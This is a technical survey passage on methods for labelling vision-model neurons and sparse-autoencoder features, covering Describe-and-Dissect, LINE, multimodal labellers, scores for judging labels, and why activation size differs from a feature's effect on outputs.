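In a second experiment, they deleted neurons from an ImageNet classifier according to the wording of their descriptions. Accuracy fell faster than with random deletions when the descriptions had many adjectives, and more slowly when the descriptions joined very different things, such as dog faces and cupcakes. This difference may come from the neurons' layers rather than from what the wording describes, because neurons with adjectives in their descriptions are most common in early layers and neurons with mixed descriptions in late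 ones.

### Captions, a summary and generated images

Bai and colleagues replaced MILAN's specially trained captioner with three ready-made models. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, has five steps:

1. The program cuts the most active regions out of the neuron's top images and adds these crops to the probing dataset. The final set of top-activating images can include both crops and whole pictures.
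2. BLIP, an image captioning model, writes a caption for each image in that set.
3. GPT-3.5 Turbo shortens the captions and proposes five descriptions of what most of them share.
4. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, makes ten pictures for each description. The program runs all 50 through the model under study and ranks them by how strongly they activate the neuron.
5. The program chooses one of the five descriptions using these ranks and the pictures' similarity to the original top images.

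The third step is needed because a caption describes only one image. Without it, a neuron that responds to the colour orange got the label "pile of oranges", which fitted just one of its top images.

In the last step, the program averages the squared ranks of each description's five best pictures and sorts the descriptions by that average. The best gets four points, the next three, and the last none. The program multiplies these points by the average CLIP similarity between the description's generated pictures and the original top images, so it doesn't always choose the label whose pictures activate the neuron most. For example, a description in first place with a similarity of 0.55 scores 2.2, while one in second place with a similarity of 0.8 scores 2.4.

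Crowd workers rated the labels of 800 ResNet-50 neurons from 1 to 5. Describe-and-Dissect averaged 4.15, CLIP-Dissect 3.67 and MILAN 3.21. In a smaller test, leaving out the generated images lowered the rating only from 3.97 to 3.84, so most of the quality seems to come from the captions and the summary. The raters saw only each neuron's top ten images, so they could not tell whether a label also fitted many images that leave the neuron inactive. Bai and colleagues chose those ten images by average activation and note that choosing them by maximum activation would probably have been better for MILAN.

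### A loop of proposals and scores

Describe-and-Dissect generates its five candidate labels only once, so if all five are wrong, the final label will be wrong. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model the scores of its earlier proposals and has it generate new ones. This method requires a neuron's activations but not the vision model's weights or gradients.

LINE starts with a scoreboard of ten concepts. The program runs 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes through the model and takes the five class names whose photographs activate the neuron most, along with five random class names. It then scores all ten on generated images, so that their scores are comparable with later ones. Each round has four steps:

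1. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, receives the concepts with their scores and a list of its earlier proposals. It writes one new concept of one to three words.
2. SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, makes five realistic photographs of the concept with varied angles and lighting.
3. The model under study processes these pictures, and the program records the neuron's activations.
4. The average activation becomes the concept's score and goes on the scoreboard.

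After ten rounds, the language model receives the three best concepts and proposes a more general one, which the program scores in the same way. The concept with the highest score becomes the label.

Zaigrajew and colleagues give the full record for neuron 1255 in a ResNet-50 that classifies scenes. The best starting concepts were "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. The language model's second-round proposal, "flat surface", scored only 0.11. Its third-round proposal, "weightlifting", scored 1.46, and the stated reason for it was that the best concepts had weights in common. Later proposals all scored much lower, including "iron" at 0.23 and the final summary, "table-based exercise", at 0.66. Two of the later rounds repeated "dumbbell" and "barbell".

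The neuron is labelled "weightlifting", but pool tables activate it more than dumbbells do. It may respond to two things, but the language model explored only related ideas once "weightlifting" had the highest score. The researchers list this narrowing of the search as a limitation for polysemantic neurons.

They compared LINE with earlier methods on 600 neurons from six trained models. The table shows two of the scores. The AUC is the probability that a generated picture of the label activates the neuron more than a random real photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. The correlation is between the neuron's activation on each real photograph and the photograph's similarity to the label, as measured by SigLIP. INVERT is a matching method that here chose a single ImageNet class name as the label.

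| Method | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE with a different image generator | 0.93 | 0.046 |
| LINE, starting concepts only | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

LINE has the best average on both scores, but part of its lead comes from how the comparison was set up. The benchmark makes its test pictures with SDXL, which LINE also uses to find its labels. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, FLUX, its AUC fell slightly but stayed above those of the other methods. Describe-and-Dissect had a fault in its cropping code for vision transformers, which affected two of the six models; on the other four, the method's AUC was between 0.77 and 0.85. LINE already had an AUC of 0.90 before the loop began, perhaps because ImageNet class names suit these neurons better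 than the common English words that CLIP-Dissect used.

The loop produced the final label for about a quarter of the neurons. It raised the AUC by 0.05 but the correlation by only 0.002. So it found labels whose pictures activate the neurons more strongly, but these labels were hardly better at predicting activations on real photographs.

All the correlations are very low. Joining LINE's three best concepts into one label raised its correlation to 0.072, which suggests that a single short phrase leaves out much of what activates a neuron. The weighted sums of concepts in Linear Explanations reached 0.38, though with a different setup.

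### Editing the labelled object out of an image

A neuron labelled "steam train" might respond to smoke or rails instead. To check this, Zaigrajew and colleagues took real photographs that strongly activate a neuron and had an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, remove the labelled object while leaving the rest of the scene. They ran both versions through a ResNet-50 scene classifier and compared the neuron's activations. Removing the steam train reduced one neuron's activation almost to zero, and removing a volcano did the same for another. A third neuron's activation fell when they removed or altered a barometer.

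This is better evidence than a set of top images, because the background stays roughly the same. But the researchers chose neurons whose labels already fitted well, and they reported individual examples rather than an average over many neurons.

The editor also sometimes failed to remove the object or changed unrelated parts of the picture. Some edited images had a different resolution, which may lower activations whatever the editor removes. For one neuron, the activation went up in one of six images. Removing another object of similar size from the same photograph would be a useful control. If the activation fell just as much, the editing itself would probably be the cause.

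The test changes the image and measures the neuron's activation, so even a perfect edit would show only what activates the neuron. It wouldn't show how the neuron affects the classifier's answer. The researchers could have checked this easily, since these neurons feed directly into the classification layer. A neuron's activation multiplied by its weight for a class is exactly what it adds to that class's score.

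### Labelling autoencoder features with multimodal models

A large multimodal model can take several images at once and write the label without separate captions. In 2025, Zhang, Shen and colleagues used one such model, LLaVA-OV-72B, to label features in a smaller one, LLaVA-NeXT-8B (*Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*). They trained a TopK sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features on layer 25 of the smaller model.

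They ran 46,684 images through the smaller model and averaged each feature's activation over the 576 image tokens. For each feature, they kept the five images with the highest averages and blacked out everything except the most active patches. The larger model then described what the visible parts had in common, or answered that it could not find an explanation.

Labelling features from their strongly activating images takes much less computing time than methods that also generate test images. Describe-and-Dissect, which generates them, takes about 39 seconds per neuron on one GPU, so it would need almost two months to label 131,072 features.

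Zhang and colleagues evaluated 5,000 of the features. A small language model shortened each description to a phrase such as "railway tracks", and a segmentation program outlined whatever matched the phrase in the five images. The average IoU between these outlines and the active regions was 0.20, compared with 0.005 for randomly chosen images. The random baseline is easy to beat because most random images probably don't contain the labelled thing. The IoU was highest for materials, at 0.39, and lowest for colours, at 0.10.

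GPT-4o and human experts also judged whether the descriptions fitted the active regions. GPT-4o accepted 89 per cent of 600 descriptions, while the experts accepted 75 per cent of a sample of 60. The gap was largest for colours, where GPT-4o accepted 92 per cent and the experts 60 per cent. Approval by a model is therefore a more lenient test of another model's labels than approval by people, although the human sample is small.

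All these checks used the same kind of strongly activating images that the labeller was given, so they provide little evidence about weaker activations. They also don't show what the features do. Zhang and colleagues tested that separately for 100 features labelled as objects. They gave the smaller model a plain white image, set one feature at a time to a high value and asked what the image showed. Only 11 of the 100 features changed the answer. Some of the others might have an effect with a different question or a real photograph, but in this test a plausible object label did not guarantee an effect.

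A feature with a modest activation can also change the output. On a picture of smiling emojis, the feature labelled "happy" had the 78th-highest activation, and many features for colours, shapes and patterns were also active. When the researchers set the "happy" feature's activation to 50, the model answered "happiness" to a question about its feelings. This shows what the feature can do at 50, but gives little evidence of its effect at its natural activation.

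### Typical errors in written labels

A labeller tends to name whatever stands out in a picture. Suppose a feature responds to leaves, and the images that activate it most strongly all show frogs sitting on leaves. A vision-language model may label the feature "frogs" even if a heatmap marks the leaves. MILAN makes the same kind of mistake when it describes the surroundings of a marked region instead of the region.

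Covering the frogs can help, but it may leave too little of the picture to recognise a leaf. Blacking out inactive patches, as Zhang and colleagues do, has this drawback and can also hide the cause of the activation. Attention moves information between patches, so a feature may be active at one patch because of something elsewhere in the image.

Bouanani and colleagues give the vision-language model two grids of whole images, one of the images that most strongly activate the unit and one of similar images that barely activate it. They prompt the model to name what appears only in the first grid. If the second grid shows frogs on bare rock, for example, "frogs" is no longer a good answer because frogs appear in both. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) instead finds labels by changing a feature and observing the output.

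Labels can also be too broad or too narrow. Bai and colleagues found that their method uses vague phrases like "patterned items" when a neuron's images have little in common. For a neuron that probably responds to animal ears, the label left out the ears and described the animals as resting. When the top images happen to share a detail that isn't needed to activate the unit, the label is more likely to be too narrow. A later section covers experiments on which activation levels to show the labeller.

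Tests with generated images detect labels that are too broad more easily than labels that are too narrow. If a neuron fires on all dogs, every picture of a Border Collie will activate it, so "Border Collie" will have a nearly perfect AUC. "Animal" will score lower because many of its pictures show cats or birds. One ResNet-50 neuron in the LINE experiments got the label "bouvier des Flandres", a breed of dog, with an AUC of 0.99. This high AUC does not show that the second-best concept, the unrelated "organ", activates the neuron almost as much, with an average activation of 2.16 against 2.25 for the dog.

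Generated pictures may also differ from the photographs the model was trained on. A request for a ship can produce a cartoon ship, and Zaigrajew and colleagues found that SDXL and FLUX tend towards stylised images. A low activation could then mean either that the label is wrong or that the picture is unsuitable. Abstract labels such as "weighted axis" are hard to draw, and generators may be poor at medical or satellite images. Bai and colleagues reply that a neuron labelled "car" should respond to every kind of car, including unfamiliar ones, and that if it doesn't, the label should be more specific. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe the neuron on all possible inputs, but a failure on cartoon cars matters less if the aim is to describe what it does on the model's usual inputs.

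The same problem can arise with real photographs. Bai and colleagues labelled the neurons of a ResNet-50 that classifies satellite images of land, using a probing dataset that also contained ordinary photographs from ImageNet and Broden. In the last stage, the most common label was "fishing", given to 42 per cent of the neurons. Removing all of these neurons did not change the accuracy for any class, probably because they respond to ordinary photographs and are inactive on satellite images. Neurons labelled "pink" or "purple" made up another 30 per cent, and removing them reduced average accuracy from 95 to 24 per cent, although removing that many active neurons at random might also do serious damage.

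## Tests of whether a label predicts activation

A label such as "lattice crust" implies that the unit will fire on images that show a lattice crust and stay inactive on the rest. To test this, a researcher gives a judge the label and a set of new images, but not the unit's activations. The judge, who can be a person or a model, marks the images that fit the label, and the researcher compares these marks with the activations. Oikarinen and colleagues stress that the test images should not include any that the labeller used. Any 20 photographs have something in common by chance, and a label based on that similarity would fit all 20 but fail to predict the unit's activations on new images.

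### Simulation and detection

In simulation with correlation scoring, the judge predicts how strongly the unit will fire on each image. Researchers first used this test on language models, and Oikarinen and Weng applied it to vision models to evaluate their linear explanations. For a label with one concept, the prediction c for an image is the probability, according to SigLIP, that the image shows the concept. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the activations a over N images:

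ρ = (1/N) Σ (a − μₐ)(c − μ꜀) / (σₐσ꜀)

Here μ is an average and σ is a standard deviation. Suppose a unit's activations on four images are 6, 4, 1 and 1, and the judge predicts 1, 1, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.94 rather than 1 because the judge gave the first two images the same value.

Detection is simpler than simulation because the judge only predicts whether the unit fires. The research group EleutherAI uses it for language models. For each feature, the researchers draw activating texts from each decile of the activation distribution and add random texts that don't activate the feature. A language model then reads the label and a few of the texts and predicts which ones activate the feature. Detection takes less compute than simulation, and smaller models can do it reliably.

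The results of a detection test fit in a confusion table. Suppose a feature fires on all kinds of pie but has the label "apple pie", and the judge sees 1,000 new images:

| | Feature fires | Feature does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Label fits the image | 18 | 2 |
| Label does not fit | 82 | 898 |

Precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the feature, here 18 of 20, or 0.90. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the label, here 18 of 100, or 0.18. Images that fit the label nearly always activate the feature, but the label is too narrow and misses most of the images that activate it. A label that is too broad has low precision and high recall. The "lattice crust" feature from the first section fired on 90 of 400 pies and on 10 other images, so the label "pie" has a precision of 0.23 and a recall of 0.90.

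Detection accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. For "apple pie" it is 91.6 per cent, which sounds good until one notices that a label fitting no image at all would get 90 per cent. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is 0.30 here, and the correlation between the label and the unit's firing is 0.38. Some papers treat the unit as the predictor and the label as the truth, which swaps precision and recall.

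### Which scores can detect a bad label

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores that researchers have used, or could use, to evaluate labels. They begin with a neuron that fires on pets, and evaluate labels for it on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall, so recall can't distinguish them. "Dog", "cat" and "pet" all have perfect precision, but only "pet" has an intersection over union (IoU) of 1.

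They turned this example into two sanity checks. The missing labels test randomly deletes half the positive labels of the concept that best fits a neuron, as if the concept had become too narrow. The extra labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding them to random images, as if the concept had become too broad. A good score should fall in both cases. The researchers ran the tests on neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90 per cent of neurons in every test.

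The table gives the results on real neurons for some of the scores. The last column comes from a separate experiment on units with a known concept, such as the class neurons of a classifier. It shows how reliably each score ranks correct neuron-concept pairs above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.

| Score | Falls with missing labels | Falls with extra labels | Ranking of known concepts |
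|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top and random images only | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

Five scores passed the tests: correlation, F1, IoU, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order, so a researcher can use either. Cosine similarity changes a lot if the neuron's activations all rise by a constant, a weakness that the tests didn't reveal.

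Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron fires on one image in 1,000 and a label fits exactly those images. If a broader label fits those images and an equal number of others, half of its predictions that the neuron will fire are wrong. But the AUC falls only from 1 to 0.9995, because the broader label still excludes nearly all the inactive images. Sparse autoencoder features fire rarely by design, so this problem affects them most.

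These results weaken several of the evaluations in earlier sections. When raters see only a unit's top images, as they did for Network Dissection and Describe-and-Dissect, the experiment measures something close to recall, and a label like "animal" can get a perfect score. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with other methods using a different version of AUC from the one in the table. Their version fell in only 53 per cent of the missing labels tests, which confirms its bias towards narrow labels.

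The last row of the table concerns the common practice of saving money by testing a label on a few top images and a few random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each. The 25 random images are unlikely to include any that the label wrongly covers, so a label that is too broad can still score well. Weighting each image according to how likely it was to be sampled would correct this.

Both tests are limited, because a score can pass them and still be poor in other ways, and because class neurons may differ from the hidden neurons that researchers most want to label.

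### Asking people about the whole activation range

Correlation passed the tests but is expensive to measure with human judges, because someone has to check every image for the concept. Crowd workers cost $0.004 per image, so three opinions on each of 50,000 images cost $600 for a single label. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reduced the cost per label to $2.16 with two techniques.

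First, the researchers chose which images to show. Ideally, the probability of drawing an image is proportional to its contribution to the correlation, which is large when, for example, the unit fires strongly and the concept is present. They didn't know in advance which images contained the concept, so they used SigLIP's predictions. They drew a fifth of the sample uniformly in case those predictions were wrong. In the final calculation, an image ten times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling gets a tenth of the weight, so the choice of images doesn't bias the result.

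Second, they corrected for careless or confused raters, who gave the wrong answer about 23 per cent of the time. At this error rate, false positives far outnumber true positives when a concept is rare. If 10 of 1,000 images contain the concept, a single rater will mark about 8 of them correctly and about 228 others by mistake. They therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 0.05, two "yes" votes out of three give a probability of only 0.15, whereas a majority vote would count the concept as present. If SigLIP supplies a prior of 0.9 for that image, the same votes give 0.97.

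The study covered 100 neurons from the last stage of a ResNet-50 and 100 from the last block of a vision transformer. Five labelling methods produced a total of 1,000 labels for these neurons, and three raters judged 180 images for each label. The evaluation cost $2,160, compared with about $90,000 for equally accurate results from uniform sampling and majority votes.

The researchers chose the five methods using SigLIP simulation, which needs no human raters. The table shows the average correlations from both evaluations, and the human evaluation includes SigLIP's priors. Linear Explanations could use only one concept per neuron here. MAIA is a language-model agent that inspects a neuron's top images, generates or edits others, and then writes a label.

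| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, raters | Transformer, SigLIP | Transformer, raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.180 | 0.297 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.136 | 0.185 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.147 | 0.134 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.118 | 0.105 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.099 | 0.150 | 0.126 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | – | 0.034 | – |
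| MILAN | 0.092 | – | 0.019 | – |

Linear Explanations came first on both models, probably because it is the only one of the five that fits a neuron's whole range of activations. The two methods that use language models to write labels did worse than CLIP-Dissect, although they take far longer to run. MAIA would need about 255 hours to label all 2,048 neurons in the ResNet-50 layer, while CLIP-Dissect needs about five minutes. The researchers think the language models' labels are too specific because they describe only the images that activate a neuron most strongly, and that the labels vary more in quality from neuron to neuron. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, suggests that such methods might do better on sparse autoencoder features, whose top images may be more representative, but neither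 version tested this.

SigLIP was involved in both choosing and scoring the labels, which may have helped Linear Explanations. When the researchers gave every image the same prior, Linear Explanations still came first on both models, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant on either.

Even the best average correlations are low. A correlation of 0.2 means that the label accounts for only 4 per cent of the variance in a neuron's activation. Some neurons had much higher correlations, such as one in the transformer that seems to fire only on ibex and mountain goats. Part of the shortfall comes from limiting each label to one concept, since full linear explanations do clearly better in the SigLIP simulation.

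### Choosing which images to show the labeller

If labels from top images are often too specific, moderately active images might produce better ones. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, using computer-generated faces (SynthFace), microscope images of head and neck tumours (Hancock) and satellite images (BigEarthNet). They trained sparse autoencoders on the class tokens of vision models. They showed GPT-4.1, a multimodal model from OpenAI, one group of images that activate a feature and one group that don't, and had it write a label for the difference. They then gave the model the label and up to 100 active and 100 inactive new images, and it judged which ones fitted the label. An image counted as active if it activated the feature at any level above zero.

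The researchers varied the lowest activation that an image needed to be shown to the labeller. "From the 50th percentile", for example, means that they drew images at random from the upper half of the feature's nonzero activations. The table gives the average F1 in per cent, where guessing gives about 50:

| Images shown to the labeller | Faces | Tumours | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 10th percentile | 59.3 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
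| From the 40th | 61.2 | 69.9 | 70.8 |
| From the 50th | 62.0 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| From the 80th | 65.0 | 68.3 | 69.7 |
| From the 90th | 64.9 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| Only the most extreme | 64.1 | 63.6 | 65.0 |

On the tumour and satellite images, labels based on the images with the highest activations scored about 6 points worse than labels based on images with moderate activations. Differences of more than a point are unlikely to be due to chance. Meissen and colleagues suggest that the images with the highest activations are often outliers. For instance, a feature for pale staining of tissue may fire most strongly on an empty slide because it is pale, but a labeller who sees only empty slides will not think of tissue. Extreme images also tend to resemble each other, so they share many details unrelated to the feature.

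The faces come from a program that controls every attribute and produces no such outliers. A high threshold helped on this dataset, but the most strongly activating faces still did slightly worse than a random selection from the top fifth. The usual practice of showing a labeller only the few most strongly activating images was therefore not the best choice on any of the three datasets.

Showing 24 images per group instead of one raised the F1 by 12.7 points on faces, 3.8 on tumours and 6.3 on satellite images.

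The researchers also tried to produce better inactive images. They moved an image's class token up and down along a feature's direction and used a diffusion model to turn both versions back into pictures. Ideally, the two pictures differ only in that feature, for example by showing the same face with and without glasses. On faces, these counterfactual pairs gave an F1 of 67.2, against 65.9 with random inactive images. But when another model, Qwen3-VL, wrote the labels, the pairs scored lower than random images (64.7 against 66.9). They also scored lower on tumours (60.5 against 68.4) and satellite images (65.2 against 69.6).

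Glasses are easy to remove from a face, but it isn't clear what a satellite image of open water should look like without the water. The diffusion model has to replace nearly everything, so the two images in the pair differ in many ways at once. Searching the dataset for real images close to the altered tokens worked better than the generated pairs on tumours, but worse than random selection on all three datasets.

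One of the failed labels, "old wooden interior background" for a face feature, is an example of low recall. Its reported precision was 0.76, its recall 0.55 and its F1 0.43. An ordinary F1 can't be lower than both precision and recall, so these figures are probably averages over the active and inactive images. They are consistent with a judge seeing old wooden interiors in about 10 of 100 active images and in none of the inactive ones, which is a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 by the definitions used above.

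Using equal numbers of active and inactive images saves money but makes broad labels look better than they are. Suppose a label fits 90 of 100 active images and 5 of 100 inactive ones, for a precision of 0.95. The average feature in the face autoencoder fires on about 4 per cent of images. At that rate, the label would fit 360 active and 480 inactive images in an ordinary set of 10,000, and its precision would be 0.43.

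A label can also score well because it names something that merely occurs together with the true concept. Meissen and colleagues derive an approximation for the score of such a label. If a feature tracks its true concept with an F1 of φ, and the proposed label overlaps with that concept to a degree c, the measured F1 is about c × φ. For example, if c is 0.9, the label "man" could score 0.86 on a feature that detects beards with an F1 of 0.95. The correct label for a slightly less reliable feature would get the same score. If beards and men nearly always appeared together, testing on more ordinary photographs would not distinguish the two cases.

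### Changing one attribute at a time

A researcher can separate attributes that occur together by editing one and leaving the other unchanged. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this for sparse autoencoders trained on image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2. They matched features to attributes that people had annotated, such as a bird's breast pattern in the CUB dataset or objects in everyday scenes in the COCO dataset, instead of asking a model to write labels.

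For each attribute, they first found the feature whose firing gives the highest F1. But an autoencoder can split one attribute between several features, so they also built small groups:

1. The program picks the feature that best matches the images with the attribute.
2. It sets aside the images that this feature already covers.
3. It picks the feature that best matches the remaining images.
4. It counts the group as active whenever any of its features fires, and stops when another feature no longer raises the F1 or the group has three.

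A large dictionary will produce some matches by luck, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. Groups of features consistently matched better than single features. Both scored well below a classifier trained directly on the image vectors, so the vectors contain information about the attributes that the autoencoder's features don't isolate.

They then used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. For birds, a solid breast might become spotted while the pose and background stay the same. For everyday scenes, the generator removed one kind of object. A classifier and a person checked the pairs. In the bird example, the group matched to "spotted" should switch on and the group matched to "solid" should switch off. Their score, TAPAScore, adds the rates at which these two changes happen, after subtracting changes in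 the wrong direction. If "spotted" switches on in 40 per cent of pairs and "solid" switches off in 30 per cent, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.7.

This score was close to zero for untrained autoencoders and for random activations, as it should be. A popular alternative, which measures how similar a feature's activating images are to each other, gave nearly the same results for trained and untrained autoencoders.

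Larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better but responded worse to the edits. With TopK autoencoders on birds, the match improved up to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, three of the four types of autoencoder showed a similar pattern. This may be because a larger dictionary contains more features for things that accompany an attribute. For example, a feature for open sea might match "white belly" because many seabirds have white bellies, but it would not react when only the belly changed.

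Across all the autoencoders, a better match was associated with a better response to edits on bird images. On everyday scenes, the correlation was near zero for groups of features and negative for single features. A good F1 on ordinary images is therefore weak evidence that a feature responds to the attribute itself.

Klotz and colleagues describe a good response to the edits as causal alignment. "Causal" here refers to the effect of changing the picture on the feature's firing. They don't test how changing a feature affects the model's behaviour, but they propose this as future work.

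### When similar models write and judge labels

Human annotations cover only what people thought to annotate, so most large studies use models to write labels and judge them. If both models make the same mistake, the test can't detect it. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), the medical model MedGemma 27B describes a feature from five of its top images. A second copy gets the same five images and must pick the right description out of five. The paper argues that because the two copies run separately with different prompts, the judge is matching text to images rather than recognising its own writing.

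That answers only part of the objection. If one copy of MedGemma mistakes a scanner artefact for a lesion, the other probably will too. The judge also sees the same images that the description came from, so the test doesn't show whether the description fits new images. And the description only has to fit better than four others. "Chest scan" could win if the others described knees, even if the feature did not activate on most chest scans.

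Meissen and colleagues offer some evidence that a judge need not favour its own labels. GPT-4.1 judged all their labels, including Qwen3-VL's. On faces above the 90th percentile, Qwen's labels scored 66.4 and GPT-4.1's own scored 64.9. This makes simple favouritism unlikely, but two models trained on similar images and text could still make the same mistakes. GPT-4.1 also judged the correct labels for 14 known attributes of the faces, which scored 88.2. Since the detectors for these attributes were imperfect, that score suggests the judge was reasonably reliable on faces. There is no equivalent check for the tumour images, where errors seem more likely.

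A low score is also hard to interpret. The unit may respond to unrelated things, the labeller may have missed a clear pattern, or the judge may have failed to recognise it. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out that, for language models, a score based on labels reflects both the quality of the features and the quality of the models that write and judge the labels. People could check a random sample of the judge's decisions, which would at least show how much of the problem lies with the judge.

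### Why these scores leave the output out

A perfect score on any of these tests does not show how much the unit affects the model's output, because the tests use only the unit's activations and the judge's marks. Randomizing the weights in every layer after the unit would make the model's answers useless, but would not change the correlation, precision, recall or F1.

Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that the most significant limitation of their framework may be that it leaves out the effect on the output. Meissen and colleagues labelled features from general-purpose vision models, and the tests involved no classifier or other program that used the class token. In that setting, a label could perfectly predict when a feature fires even if no one had decided what the model would output.

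## When activation size can and cannot measure importance

Labelling programs already record a unit's activations, but measuring its effect requires running the model again with the unit changed. Researchers who rank features by activation, or who treat activation mass as importance, assume that activations can substitute for measured effects. For a simple kind of output, we can work out exactly when this assumption holds.

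### Activation times alignment

Suppose a sparse autoencoder splits a layer's activation vector x into features:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + r

Here zⱼ is the activation of feature j, dⱼ is its decoder direction, and r is everything else, including the reconstruction error. Suppose also that an output s, such as the score for the class "pie", depends linearly on x:

s = w · x + c

The vector w contains the weights with which the output reads the layer. Setting feature j to zero takes zⱼdⱼ out of x and leaves the rest as it was, so the score falls by

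effect of feature j = zⱼ (w · dⱼ)

The dot product w · dⱼ is the feature's alignment with the output. A feature raises the score if its alignment is positive and lowers it if its alignment is negative. If the decoder direction dⱼ is perpendicular to w, the feature has no effect on the score, however strongly it fires.

If dⱼ has length one, zⱼ is the length of the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction. It is therefore a good measure of how much of x the feature rebuilds, which is a different quantity from its effect on the score. Three features with invented numbers show how far apart the two can be:

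| Feature | Activation | Alignment with "pie" | Effect on the "pie" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| indoor light | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| cake | 8 | −0.3 | −2.4 |
| lattice crust | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The most active feature, "indoor light", has the smallest effect on the "pie" score. The "cake" feature has the largest effect, but it lowers the score, and removing it would raise the score by 2.4. Together, these two most active features have 90 per cent of the activation mass and lower the score by 1.9, so it would be wrong to explain the answer "pie" by either of them.

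The alignment also depends on which output is measured. A feature that adds 2 to the scores of both "pie" and "tart" has a large effect on each score but does not change which is higher.

In the steering test from the first section, Kulkarni and colleagues set every feature to the same activation, so activation size cannot explain why only some features moved the answer towards their labels.

### Units without a common scale

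The activation size of a network's own neurons is partly arbitrary. A ReLU neuron with incoming weights u and bias b computes h = ReLU(u · x + b) and passes h to the next layer through its outgoing weights v. Multiplying u and b by five changes the activation to 5h, because ReLU(5t) = 5 ReLU(t). If v is also divided by five, the next layer still receives the same input, because 5h × v/5 = hv.

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves this for fully connected networks, and *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) extends it to networks with pooling and skip connections. Each neuron can have its own factor. For example, two neurons with activations 3 and 2 and outgoing weights 0.5 and 1 add 1.5 and 2 to a class score. Multiplying the second neuron's activation by five and dividing its outgoing weight by five gives an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.2. The second neuron now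 has the larger activation, but it still adds 2 to the score.

Rescaling a neuron's activations doesn't affect its label, because the order of its top-activating images and the neuron's correlation with any concept stay the same. Rescaling only makes comparisons of activation size between neurons meaningless.

The scale a neuron reaches in training depends on more than what the neuron computes. According to *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026), rescaling a neuron changes how fast its incoming weights learn relative to its outgoing ones, so the final size of its activations can depend on the starting weights. Most vision transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU for which the rescaling identity does not hold exactly. But their neurons still have different outgoing weights, so their raw activations are no easier to compare.

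Activation sizes in a sparse autoencoder can be compared directly across features if every decoder direction has length one, because an activation of 6 then always adds a vector of length 6. Without that constraint, a researcher has to multiply each activation by the length of its decoder direction before comparing features.

In a trained ReLU autoencoder, multiplying one feature's encoder weights and bias by five and dividing its decoder direction by five leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Under TopK, such rescaling can change the reconstruction unless every feature is scaled by the same factor, because TopK keeps only the k largest activations. If k is 2 and three features have activations of 6, 5 and 3 before selection, TopK keeps the 6 and the 5. Multiplying the third feature's activation by five makes it 15, which displaces the 5 and changes the reconstruction.

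Relative size therefore determines which features a TopK autoencoder uses. But the selection doesn't use w, so a feature can be among the top k on every image and still have no effect on the class score.

### When a larger activation means a larger effect

The alignment between a given feature and a given output is constant, so with a linear readout, the feature's effect on that output is proportional to its activation. If the pie feature has an activation of 6 on one photograph and 2 on another, removing it changes the score three times as much on the first. Sorting images by activation also sorts them by the size of the effect. This holds for the averaged channels at the end of a ResNet-50, because each class score is a weighted sum of them.

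Ranking two features by activation gives the wrong order if the less active feature has the larger alignment and the alignments differ by a larger factor than the activations. In the table above, "indoor light" is five times as active as "lattice crust", but its alignment is one-twelfth as large. With a linear readout, computing the alignment takes one dot product per feature. In earlier layers, researchers can use gradients to approximate it.

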